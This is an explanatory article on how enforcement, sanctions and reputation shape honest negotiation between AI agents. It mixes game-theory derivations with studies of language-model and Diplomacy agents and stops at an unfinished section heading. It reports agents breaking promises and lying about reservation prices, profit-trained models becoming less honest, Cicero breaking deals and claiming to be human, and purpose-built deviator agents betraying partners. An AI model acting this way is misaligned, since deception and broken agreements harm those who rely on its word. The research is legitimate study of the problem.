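# Commitment enforcement, sanctions and reputation as incentives for honest negotiation between AI agents

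## What is a promise worth when nothing enforces it?

AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by making a series of their own decisions, increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. They negotiate prices, divide up tasks and settle joint plans, and often end by promising what each will do next. Suppose two agents agree to cooperate and then choose their moves in private. Neither learns the other's choice until it is too late to change its own, so either could break the agreement. One line of research combines game theory with machine learning to study what would make such agents keep their agreements, and how much it helps if others notice a broken agreement and punish it.

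Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, uses the following payoffs, with the first agent's points listed first in each cell.

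| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two agents each earn 1 point if both defect. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and adds 2 to its partner's score. If the second agent cooperates, the first earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second defects, the first earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns the first agent one more point in either case, so if it cares only about its own points, it will defect whatever it expects its partner to do. The second agent faces the same payoffs. If both care only about their own points, both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each by cooperating.

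Defecting is each agent's best response, the behaviour that earns it the most given how the other behaves. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that only the order of the payoffs matters: an agent earns the most by defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating alone. A game is called a social dilemma when each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if they all do so.

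If the agents talk first and each promises to cooperate, the payoffs do not change. Defecting is still an agent's best choice, whether or not it believes the other's promise. It earns 3 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The promise also carries no information, because an agent that means to defect has as much reason to make it as one that means to cooperate. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the temptation to deviate from an announcement as the most an agent could earn by deviating while everyone else does as announced, minus what it would earn by doing as it announced. For two agents that have both announced cooperation, that is 3 − 2 = 1. If both have announced defection, it is 1 − 1 = 0, and neither has any reason to go back on its word.

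Promises can work without enforcement when both sides benefit from keeping them. Two drivers who tell each other which side of the road they will take have good reason to do as they said, because a mismatch would hurt them both. The problem is promises that an agent would profit from breaking.

Recent language models play one-shot games much as theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, without communicating beforehand, and the newer models defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Because the models were told to maximise their own points, the result shows that they can read a payoff table but is weaker evidence that they are generally selfish.

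### Agreements, breaches and sanctions

An agreement here is a joint plan that two or more agents accept before they act. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of the board game Diplomacy, expresses this mathematically. Without an agreement, agent *i* may take any action in a set *A*ᵢ. The agreement restricts the agent to a smaller set *R*ᵢ, and any action in *A*ᵢ but outside *R*ᵢ violates the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, *A*ᵢ contains cooperating and defecting, and an agreement to cooperate leaves only cooperating in *R*ᵢ, so defecting is a breach. More generally, a breach is an action that an agent's own agreement or public announcement ruled out.

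When an agreement is not enforced, the messages that produced it are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and sending them has no direct effect on payoffs. A binding agreement is one that the environment enforces. The environment can remove the forbidden actions, so that an agent that has agreed to cooperate cannot defect, or it can make an agreed payment automatic. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2 points. If the partner cooperates, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1. Cooperating is now better in both cases, so neither agent needs to trust the other.

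A sanction is a response to a breach that lowers the breaching agent's payoff. Unlike the automatic payment, a sanction requires another agent to choose to impose it, which may lower that agent's own payoff. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches others deciding how to deal with that agent.

### Broken promises, false statements and selfish play

An agent can break a promise without harming anyone, announce that it will behave badly and keep its word, or lie without making a promise. Experiments on "honest" AI agents differ in whether they measure promise-keeping, good behavior or truthfulness, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

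A promise concerns the agent's own future action, so anyone who sees both the announcement and the action can compare them. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which five agents dine together and split the bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if all ordered the cheap one. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one almost every time. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about as often, so a count of broken promises would rate the two groups alike. Yet the Llama-4-Maverick agents earned 2.99 points each, where full cooperation yields 3, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.

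The same experiment separates promises an agent never meant from those it later abandoned. Each agent writes a private plan, makes a public announcement, and then acts. The announcement is insincere if it differs from the plan, and it is broken if the agent then acts differently. Because the plan is itself text generated by the model, it may not reveal what drove the agent's choice.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* uses a looser test. The experimenters assigned the announcements and counted a lie whenever a model's action differed from the one assigned. This allows a clean comparison because every model faces the same temptations, but "promise" is a generous word for an announcement the agent didn't choose to make. Shi and colleagues also sort the deviations by who gains. For example, an agent that announces it will not volunteer for a burdensome job, then does it because nobody else has, breaks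 its word to everyone's benefit.

A false statement of fact concerns something already true or false when the agent speaks. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over groceries. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price it should accept, and in most conditions at least one side did not know the other's. One seller, running on Claude Opus 4.7, claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one. It broke no promise. The buyer also had no way of checking, then or later, and this matters a good deal for punishment: a breach usually comes to light when the agent moves, while a lie about a private number may never come to light at all. (Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that they use words like "lying" metaphorically, without attributing real intentions to the models. The same caution applies to most of this literature.)

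The same agent can break promises and lie about itself. Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy against people, broke deals it had agreed to, according to *AI Deception* (2023). When a human player asked where it had been after an absence, it also answered as if it were a person with a girlfriend. Human players tell different kinds of lies too. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues sorted the messages from twelve Diplomacy games whose players had marked their own lies. Of the 842 lies, 286 were about moves, 79 were false excuses, pretended loyalty or withheld information, and more than half fitted none of these categories.

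Finally, an agent that says nothing and then defects has deceived nobody, and an agent can cooperate after announcing that it would defect. Tewolde and colleagues measure cooperation, which shows whether a remedy produces good outcomes but, as Shi and colleagues point out, not whether the agents did what they said they would.

### Three remedies

Talk doesn't change the payoffs, so a remedy has to change the consequences of breaking a promise. The most direct remedy is for the injured partner to retaliate. This is a form of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you earlier, and it requires that the two continue to deal with each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent might cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for good. The partner gains 1 extra point in the round when it first defects, but then earns 1 point per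 round instead of 2, so whether it benefits from cheating depends on how likely further rounds are.

Many agents will meet a given partner only once, so later partners have to learn of a breach and act on it. This is indirect reciprocity, which means treating an agent according to how it treated others. It requires an accurate record that reaches those later partners, and they must be willing to respond to a breach that did not harm them. They must also interpret the record correctly, because an agent that defected only against a known cheat looks like a cheat itself in a bare list of its moves.

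The last remedy is to make the agreement binding, as courts do for people and as software can do for agents. The agents then no longer decide whether to punish, but this requires terms agreed in advance and an enforcer with power over the agents' actions or money. Kramár and colleagues, whose own agents rely on retaliation, mention reputation systems and courts as other ways people deter broken agreements. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give a reason to want such help, which is that punishing also hurts the punisher, so agents have an incentive to stop doing it.

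Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, a sufficiently full record of past conduct and enforceable payments can each support mutual cooperation in equilibrium. The first two can do so as long as the interaction is likely enough to continue. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so agents that all expect each other to defect can keep defecting even with one of these remedies in place.

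### What an agent learns when only results count

Game theory is about agents that calculate their best move. Many AI agents instead learn their behaviour by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The agent tries something and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour followed by high rewards becomes more likely and behaviour followed by low rewards less likely. After many repetitions, the agent may be very good at the task even though nobody specified how to do it. The designers choose the reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns it.

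Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain in this way. In each training step, the model attempted 64 scenarios 16 times each. The training program ranked the 16 attempts at each scenario by the model's profit, counting a failure to reach a deal as zero, and shifted the model towards the highest-ranked attempts. The reward included no term for honesty or deception. The trained buyer pushed the price down by 45% of the gap between the two sides' reservation prices. Another language model rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and the trained buyer's score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by as much as 0.72.

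A message affects profit only through what it leads the partner to do, so a misleading claim that wins a better price scores higher than a truthful one that does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, against a partner that believes promises, promising to cooperate and then defecting scores 3, while keeping the promise scores 2, so training tends towards defection. If the partner is learning too, it will stop cooperating with agents that promise, and both will end up scoring 1. Something similar happened when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers and sellers through self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. The trained agents closed fewer deals than the untrained model, and in some conditions their combined gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

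It is harder to say how much of this is lying. After self-play the model's messages stayed bland, and the damage came from offers that went past the other side's limit. Untrained models also misled their partners but gained little from it, since the side that knew both reservation prices usually ended up with the smaller share. Elsewhere, deception does seem to help slightly. *PieArena* (2026) finds that in language-model negotiations, each extra lie per message relative to the opponent was associated with about 3 percentage points more of the gains. This is a small correlation, but training that repeats the same comparison thousands of times can build on a small advantage.

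Reinforcement learning might also teach an agent to punish agents that cheat, if punishing them increases its reward. So it matters whether designers programmed an agent to retaliate or it learned to do so in training. Programmed retaliation can show how punishment affects a cheating agent, but not that agents would learn to punish on their own.

### Diplomacy

Much of the evidence on broken agreements comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a great power in Europe before the First World War. Before every turn the players negotiate, usually in private groups of two or three. They then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them all at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province generally needs support from a second unit, often another player's. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, provinces that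 also determine how many units each power can keep. Under the Renegade Game Studios rulebook (2023), players may say anything they like, and neither discussions nor written agreements bind them. In one of its worked examples, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to stay. Germany has ordered an army into Prussia and a fleet into the province its army was leaving, and neither can move. The rules offer Germany no redress, so it can respond to the lie only with its own units on a later turn.

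## When does the threat of punishment make honesty pay?

The prospect of German retaliation restrains Russia only if Russia cares about later turns. Game theorists study this kind of restraint with models in which the same agents play one game repeatedly. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, called such a sequence of games a supergame. His main example was competing firms, which know they will face the same rivals in every period.

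Suppose two agents agree to cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Honesty here means keeping that agreement. After each round, they play another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. If δ = 0.8, they play five rounds on average, and neither knows which round will be the last.

### What a breach costs

A breach earns the agent an extra *g* in the round when it happens. With probability *q* the partner detects it, and from then on the partner's response costs the agent *L* in every round they play. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of later rounds is therefore δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which sums to δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying this by *q* and *L* gives the expected cost of the breach, and honesty is a best response when the gain is no larger:

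*g* ≤ *q*δ*L*/(1 − δ)

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, *g* and *L* are both 1 if the partner responds to a breach by defecting for good. When detection is certain, the condition becomes 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which holds if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, the agents can expect four later rounds, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ 4*q* and the partner needs to catch only one breach in four.

An agent that gets away with one breach can try again, but each attempt is the same gamble, so repeated cheating raises its expected score only if a single breach does. When the chance of detection is exactly 25%, an agent that cheats until its partner catches it expects 10 points in total, the same as an agent that never cheats.

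The condition is harder to meet when the temptation is large. At δ = 0.8 the partner can threaten a loss of at most 4 points, so an agent that could gain 5 extra points from one well-timed breach would take them even if detection were certain. The same threat might have kept that agent honest through dozens of ordinary rounds. The condition is also hard to meet when a partner can hardly ever check a lie, because *q* is close to 0 and even a small gain is enough to make lying worthwhile. If partners change, *q* has to include the chance that the next partner learns of the breach.

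*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives an example of what happens when δ falls. When a manufacturer starts to go under, even its best customers stop paying, claiming that the goods are defective or were delivered late. They don't expect to do business with it again, so they have little to lose.

Slow detection also weakens the threat. If the partner responds *d* rounds after the first breach, the cheater collects its gain in each round until then. With *g* and *L* both equal to 1, honesty is worthwhile only if δᵈ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, a delay of three rounds meets this condition (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but a delay of four does not (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). In a short article adapted from the book, Axelrod applies this point to arms control, arguing that a treaty can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they accumulate.

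### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

The partner's strategy in this calculation is called grim trigger. It cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects for ever. This punishment is harsh, but neither agent gains by abandoning it alone, because once both expect defection, an agent that went back to cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1. An equilibrium is called subgame-perfect if, as here, carrying out each threat would still be a best response when the time came. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit Friedman with the general result. If all agents prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, they can sustain that outcome by threatening to revert to that equilibrium for ever, provided δ is high enough.

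Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy. An agent using it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so it answers one defection with one defection. Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament, and tit-for-tat beat the other 13 entries. After publishing the results, he ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

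Tit-for-tat can deter cheating about as well as grim trigger. Axelrod shows that the most effective ways to exploit it are to defect every time or to alternate between defecting and cooperating. With the payoffs used here, neither earns more than steady cooperation if δ is at least 0.5. With Axelrod's own payoffs, where a lone defector earns 5 and mutual cooperation yields 3, alternating is more tempting, so the threshold rises to two-thirds.

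But a tit-for-tat agent may have reason not to retaliate. Suppose two such agents are cooperating at δ = 0.8 and one defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, the first copies that defection a round later, and they keep alternating. The retaliating agent earns 3, 0, 3 and so on, for an expected total of 8.33. If it overlooks the mistake, both return to cooperation and its expected total is 10. For any δ above 0.5, the threat of tit-for-tat deters a partner, but an agent earns more by overlooking a single breach than by retaliating.

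### False alarms

Honest agents can be punished too, because in many settings an agent sees only the result of its partner's action, and a bad result can have an innocent cause. Suppose that in every round there is a 5% chance that an honest agent's partner wrongly concludes the agent has cheated and defects forever.

Let *V* be the total an honest agent can expect from now on, with δ = 0.8. Once punishment has begun, the agent earns 1 per round and can expect 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Before that, it earns 2 in the current round. If there is another round, it is still in good standing with probability 0.95:

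*V* = 2 + 0.8 × (0.95*V* + 0.05 × 5) = 2.2 + 0.76*V*

This gives *V* = 2.2/0.24, or about 9.17, compared with 10 when there are no false alarms. A breach now gains 1 point and raises the chance of punishment from 5% to *q*. Punishment costs 9.17 − 5 = 4.17 points if the game continues. Honesty is a best response when

1 ≤ 0.8 × (*q* − 0.05) × 4.17

and so *q* must be at least 0.35. The 5% false-alarm rate has raised the required detection rate by ten percentage points, from 25% to 35%. Half of the increase arises because the agent would have run a 5% risk of punishment even if it had been honest. The other half arises because a relationship that may collapse by accident is worth less, so the agent has less to lose by cheating. If false alarms reached 37.5%, even certain detection would barely be enough.

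Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a group might sustain an agreement when its members cannot directly observe cheating. In their model, firms secretly agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, and the price can fall either because a rival overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms therefore set a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement.

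In equilibrium, the extra profit a firm could make by producing slightly more exactly balances the added risk of setting off a price war. Price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough, even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they go through with the price war because every other firm is doing so, and because each firm would start to overproduce if low prices had no consequences. Frequent punishment among agents is therefore poor evidence that they often cheat. With perfect detection, agents never carry out a threat that works, so an observer can't tell whether there is a threat.

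Green and Porter's price wars are temporary, which makes mistakes less harmful but also weakens deterrence. If the partner in the prisoner's dilemma defects for only two rounds and then forgives, the numbers at δ = 0.8 change as follows.

| Response to an apparent breach | Detection needed without false alarms | Value of honesty with 5% false alarms | Detection needed with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
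| Defect for ever | 25% | 9.17 | 35% |
| Defect for two rounds | 69% | 9.66 | 79% |

Forgiving quickly saves honest agents about half a point, but it works only if the partner catches most breaches. Acting on weaker evidence, such as a partner's complaint, may catch more breaches but will usually cause more false alarms. Agents can also agree to something less ambitious. Green and Porter note that firms do best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter.

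### How much repetition allows

Repetition can support other patterns of play besides steady cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin prove several versions of the folk theorem, an older result about which average payoffs an equilibrium can produce. If δ is close enough to 1, these include any feasible averages that give each agent more than the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure 1 point per round by defecting, so any feasible averages above 1 for both agents qualify.

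Some of these patterns are unfair. Suppose one agent always cooperates while the other defects in every third round. The first averages 1.33 points and the second 2.33. Both averages are above 1, so if δ is high enough, the threat of permanent defection can make the first agent keep this bargain. An honest agent would keep it too.

With so many equilibria, cheap talk becomes useful because agents can use it to agree on which self-enforcing pattern they will both follow. Farrell and Maskin (1989) observe in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that theorists who focus on the good equilibria seem to assume that the players negotiated beforehand.

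However, grim trigger by itself treats an agent that announces it will defect and then does so the same as one that promises to cooperate and then defects. To reward promise-keeping as such, a partner has to compare the action with the agreement.

Permanent defection is an equilibrium whatever the value of the discount factor δ, so the folk theorem does not guarantee that agents will cooperate. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, many other equilibria appear, including cooperation backed by grim trigger.

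### A known last round

These results hold only if the agents do not know which round will be the last. Suppose both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Neither has to fear retaliation after round ten, so both defect in that round. In round nine, each expects the other to defect in the next round whatever happens now, so keeping the agreement gains nothing and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Fudenberg and Maskin note that constant defection is the only equilibrium for any fixed number of rounds, however large.

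Threats unravel in the same way. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, describes the chain-store paradox, which Selten set out in 1978. A chain store faces a series of local competitors and would like to fight the early ones to scare off the rest. But everyone knows it has no reason to fight the last competitor, since there is nobody left to scare. It then has no reason to fight the one before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

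Real agents often do better than this. Fudenberg and Maskin mention anecdotal and experimental evidence that cooperation is likely even in long games with a fixed end, and they develop an explanation that other theorists had proposed. Suppose each agent believes there is a small chance that its partner is irrationally committed to grim trigger. A selfish agent then has reason to cooperate early on, because defecting would forfeit many rounds of cooperation with such a partner.

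With the payoffs used here, their argument gives a bound on how long cooperation can last. Suppose *k* rounds remain, including the current one, and the chance of a committed partner is 5%. An agent that defects now earns at most 3 this round and 1 in each later round, or *k* + 2 in total. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects earns 2*k* with a committed partner. With any other partner, it earns at least 0 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when 0.05 × 2*k* + 0.95 × (*k* − 1) ≥ *k* + 2, which holds for *k* of 59 or more. In a 200-round game, even purely selfish agents can therefore cooperate for the first 142 rounds in equilibrium, although cooperation still unravels before the end.

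The argument also depends on the game. If the one-shot game has several equilibria, agents can agree to finish with a good one if everybody has behaved and a bad one otherwise, so they still have something to lose in the closing rounds. In other games, players may be able to tell that the end is near even if nobody has announced it. For example, a Diplomacy player about to win by capturing its eighteenth supply centre has little reason to fear retaliation.

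### Who pays for the punishment?

When two agents play grim trigger, the one that was cheated protects itself by refusing to cooperate, and this also punishes its partner. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate also harms members who did not cheat. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out that cooperators who withdraw escape exploitation but lose the benefits of working together. A sanction aimed only at the cheat preserves those benefits, but somebody has to bear the burden of imposing it.

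Suppose five agents have agreed to cooperate, and any of them can spend 1 point to fine a cheat 4 points. If the fine makes the cheat cooperate again, all the honest agents benefit equally, including those that spent nothing. Each would therefore prefer that another agent impose the fine, and if all of them wait, the cheat goes unpunished. An agent that cooperates but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free rider. Tewolde and colleagues give agents that always cooperate as an example. These agents never break an agreement, but a cheat could easily exploit a population made up entirely of them.

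One answer is to punish agents that fail to punish. But that second punishment may hurt the punisher too, so agents need a third to enforce it, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show how this can fail. In one of their games, a punisher has to accept −2 points per round to hold the cheat to 0. Since punishing hurts more than being punished, each further level of punishment has to last longer than the one before. As long as the discount factor δ is below 1, losses in the distant future count for little, and at some level no punishment is long enough.

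Two agents can make the threat of punishment credible by punishing each other for a limited time after any deviation, and starting the punishment again if either fails to do its part. With three or more agents, the punishers instead receive a slightly better share once the punishment is over. This requires a way to reward the punishers without rewarding the cheat. The method fails in a three-player game where everyone always receives the same payoff, because anything that helps a punisher helps the cheat equally.

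*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists other conditions that have overcome second-order free-riding in models, including competition between groups, reputation, the freedom to opt out, and networks in which agents deal mainly with their neighbours. Each of these adds something to the game besides the option to punish.

### The temptation to forgive

Even if both agents are willing to punish, they may prefer to negotiate a return to cooperation. Suppose one agent has cheated and grim trigger now requires permanent defection, which will earn each of them 1 point per round. The cheat proposes that they return to cooperating, which earns each of them 2. Both would gain, so the injured agent has good reason to accept. But if the cheat could foresee this, the threat never deterred it. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who believe they can sustain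 cooperation are unlikely to give it up forever because one of them cheated once. Green and Porter's price wars seem even more vulnerable to this objection, because the firms all know that nobody cheated and would all gain by ending the war.

Farrell and Maskin's remedy is a punishment that the injured agent does not want to cancel. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheat must cooperate while its partner defects, after which both return to cooperation. At δ = 0.8 and with certain detection, one round of this is enough. The cheat earns 0 in that round, so its expected total from complying is 0.8 × 10 = 8. This makes the original breach worth 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, less than the 10 it could expect from honesty. If the cheat defects during the punishment round, it earns 1 and faces the same punishment in the next round, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, which is less than the 8 from complying. The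 injured agent can expect 3 + 8 = 11 from carrying out the punishment, compared with 10 from forgiving at once.

This solution works well for the prisoner's dilemma, but the threat of renegotiation limits what agents can enforce in other games. Farrell and Maskin analyse two firms that compete on price and want to share the highest possible joint profit. Even if the firms are very patient, the agreement survives renegotiation only if each gets at least about 32% of the profit. If they compete by choosing quantities, each needs just over a ninth of the profit. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no punishment survives renegotiation, and the players can do no better than if they played only once.

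Compensation of this kind also requires both agents to understand what is happening, because the injured agent's moves look exactly like exploitation while it collects what it is owed. If the agent that cheated has no concept of making amends, it will see only defection and may defect in return.

### From equilibrium to learning

Agents have no reason to leave an equilibrium once they are in it, but they still have to reach it. Farrell and Maskin remark in passing that they assume players reach an equilibrium at all. That is a large assumption for agents that learn by trial and error. Training on one-shot dilemmas tends to produce defection, as Tewolde and colleagues also note. Repetition makes cooperation possible in principle, but a learning agent discovers the penalty for a breach only if its partner already retaliates.

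Two agents that start training by choosing at random in every round do not respond to each other's earlier choices. Defecting therefore goes unpunished, and training pushes both agents towards it. Once both always defect, retaliation brings no benefit, because an agent that answers defection with defection behaves just like one that always defects.

Axelrod is more hopeful, arguing that agents can arrive at cooperation by trial and error, imitation or even blind selection of whatever succeeds. His tournaments are limited evidence for this, because people wrote the programs and built retaliation into tit-for-tat. His argument about how cooperation could spread is more relevant. In a population that always defects, a single tit-for-tat agent does slightly worse than everyone else, but a small cluster of them can do better if they meet one another often enough. With his payoffs and a continuation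 probability of 0.9, only about 5% of their interactions need to be with each other. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.8, about 17% do.

Training may not provide such a cluster. An agent that happens to learn tit-for-tat during self-play may face earlier copies of itself that still always defect. It can expect 4 points against them, while an agent that keeps defecting can expect 5.

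## What happened when Diplomacy agents could break agreements and be punished for it?

Kramár and colleagues programmed retaliation into their Diplomacy agents rather than having the agents learn it. Some agents kept every agreement, some broke agreements when it looked profitable, and some punished any partner that cheated them. The researchers had these types play thousands of games against one another and compared how often each won.

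Diplomacy differs from a repeated prisoner's dilemma in ways that affect both cheating and punishment. The position changes every turn, so a breach that would gain nothing on one turn may decide the game on the next. The victim of a breach can also lose the units it would need to retaliate. Because only one player can win, whatever two players do to each other affects the other five, and successful cooperation between two agents hurts the rest.

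### How the silent agents choose their moves

The research started with agents that Anthony and colleagues (2020) had trained to play without communicating, as described in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Each agent has two neural networks. The policy network takes the board position as input and gives a probability for each set of orders a player might issue. The value network estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Both networks first learned from games between people and then improved through reinforcement learning.

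To choose its orders, an agent samples candidates from the policy network, along with guesses at what the other six players will do. The rules involve no chance, so it can work out exactly which position each combination would produce. The value network rates those positions, and the agent issues the candidate with the best average rating. Anthony and colleagues call this procedure Sampled Best Response. It relies on samples because a single turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions. It looks only one turn ahead, so later events affect the choice only through the value network's estimate.

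### What the agents could agree to

Kramár and colleagues let pairs of these agents make contracts. In a contract *D* = (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), agent *i* agrees to choose only actions in the set *R*ᵢ, and agent *j* only actions in *R*ⱼ. In an example from Bachrach and Kramár, Red promises to move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and not to move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy. In return, Green promises to move from Brest to Gascony. Each contract covers only the coming turn, so agents that want a lasting alliance have to renew their contract every turn.

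The agents negotiated under one of two protocols. In the simpler one, Mutual Proposal, the only contract a pair can make is peace for one turn. Peace means that neither agent may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit to do so. Each agent tells every other agent whether it proposes peace, and a pair has a deal only if both propose it. An agent can be at peace with several others at once, and its orders must then satisfy all the contracts.

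To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the coming turn with and without the contract. If its estimated chance of winning is, say, 17% with peace and 15% without, it proposes the contract. It uses the same sampled orders in both simulations and redraws only those that would break the peace, so the difference between the two estimates reflects the contract more than random variation in the sampling.

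The other protocol, Propose-Choose, lets two agents agree on the exact orders for every unit they control. Each agent may first offer one contract to each of the other six. It then picks one contract from all those it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one. An agent can therefore make at most one deal per turn, and a greedy offer will probably lose to a better one from somebody else. An agent can also signal that it would accept either its own offer or its partner's. If both do so but rank the two differently, the protocol picks one at random.

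### Choosing among possible deals

An agent negotiating under Propose-Choose needs a contract that helps it win but that a partner will also accept. Kramár and colleagues balance these aims with the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. For each possible deal, the agent calculates how much each side would gain compared with no deal, then multiplies the two gains. The solution is the deal with the largest product.

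Suppose Red has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and Green has a 20% chance. The table compares three contracts they could sign, with gains in percentage points.

| Contract | Red's chance | Green's chance | Product of gains | Product if Green could reach 23% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 21% | 8 × 1 = 8 | Green refuses |
| B | 14% | 24% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| C | 12% | 26% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

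Contract A adds the most to their combined chances, but nearly all of the gain goes to Red. Contract B has the largest product, so the agents prefer it. The last column shows what happens if Green could raise its chance to 23% by dealing with Blue instead. Green would then be barely better off under B, and the best choice becomes C, which gives Green more.

Agents that maximise the product of their gains never settle on a deal if another would leave both better off. Doubling all of one side's gains doesn't change how the deals rank, so a weak player with small gains to make has as much influence on the result as a strong one.

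In a real game the agents have to estimate all these numbers. Each agent shortlists promising orders for itself and its partner, favouring orders that help both, and simulates the coming turn for every combination. It also simulates the other players' negotiations to estimate what each could get elsewhere. It finds the best deal for every pair, uses those deals to update everyone's alternatives, and repeats. Once the offers are made, it compares the highest-scoring deals with each partner and picks the one that is best for itself.

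### When agreements bind

In the first experiment, no agent could break a contract. Kramár and colleagues gave between one and six of the seven seats to negotiating agents, called Baseline Negotiators, and the rest to silent agents. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. Both types of agent used the same networks and chose moves in the same way. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal.

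Each negotiator's advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since it had more partners to choose from. The highest ratio, 2.49, therefore comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent. If the seven players' win rates add up to 100%, each negotiator won about 16% of these games and the silent agent about 6%. Seven identical agents would each win about 14%, so most of the ratio comes from the silent agent's losses. If all seven negotiated, they would again average 14%, because an agent in Diplomacy benefits from making agreements only if some other player is worse off.

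The protocols differ in more than how exact their promises are, so comparing them does not show that exact promises are worth more than general ones. A peace contract only rules out attacks, while a full set of orders can have Green's fleet support Red's army into a province that Red could not take alone. Kramár and colleagues point out that agents might do better under Mutual Proposal with a different type of contract. They also programmed the negotiators under Propose-Choose to ignore silent agents, so that no negotiator would waste its one choice on a partner that could not reply.

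### Two ways to cheat

Kramár and colleagues then removed the enforcement. Agents still made contracts in the same way, but could then issue any legal orders. The researchers built two types of cheat. Both negotiate exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does, so a partner cannot recognise them by their offers.

A Simple Deviator signs a contract and then chooses its orders as if it had not. It does not look for opportunities to cheat, and its orders may happen to comply. Even so, it clearly outperformed the Baseline Negotiators, probably because its partner still keeps to the contract. An honest agent that has agreed to peace leaves the Simple Deviator's provinces alone and plans its moves assuming it is safe from attack.

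A Conditional Deviator cheats deliberately. It assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then compares the best orders it could issue with the best orders that would keep its own side of the deal. It cheats whenever it estimates any gain from doing so, even if cheating would only raise its chance of winning from 18% to 19%.

Under Propose-Choose, the Conditional Deviator has a large advantage over an honest partner. The contract lists every order the partner has promised to issue, so the Conditional Deviator knows those orders before it chooses its own, while the other players have to guess them. Unlike promises in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a Baseline Negotiator's promises are informative, so an agent that breaks agreements can exploit them.

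Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators, but Baseline Negotiators are unusually easy to exploit. After a betrayal, they will sign a new contract with the same agent on the next turn and again plan as if it will comply. The figure therefore measures the advantage of cheating against partners that never react to it.

### Refusing to deal and fighting back

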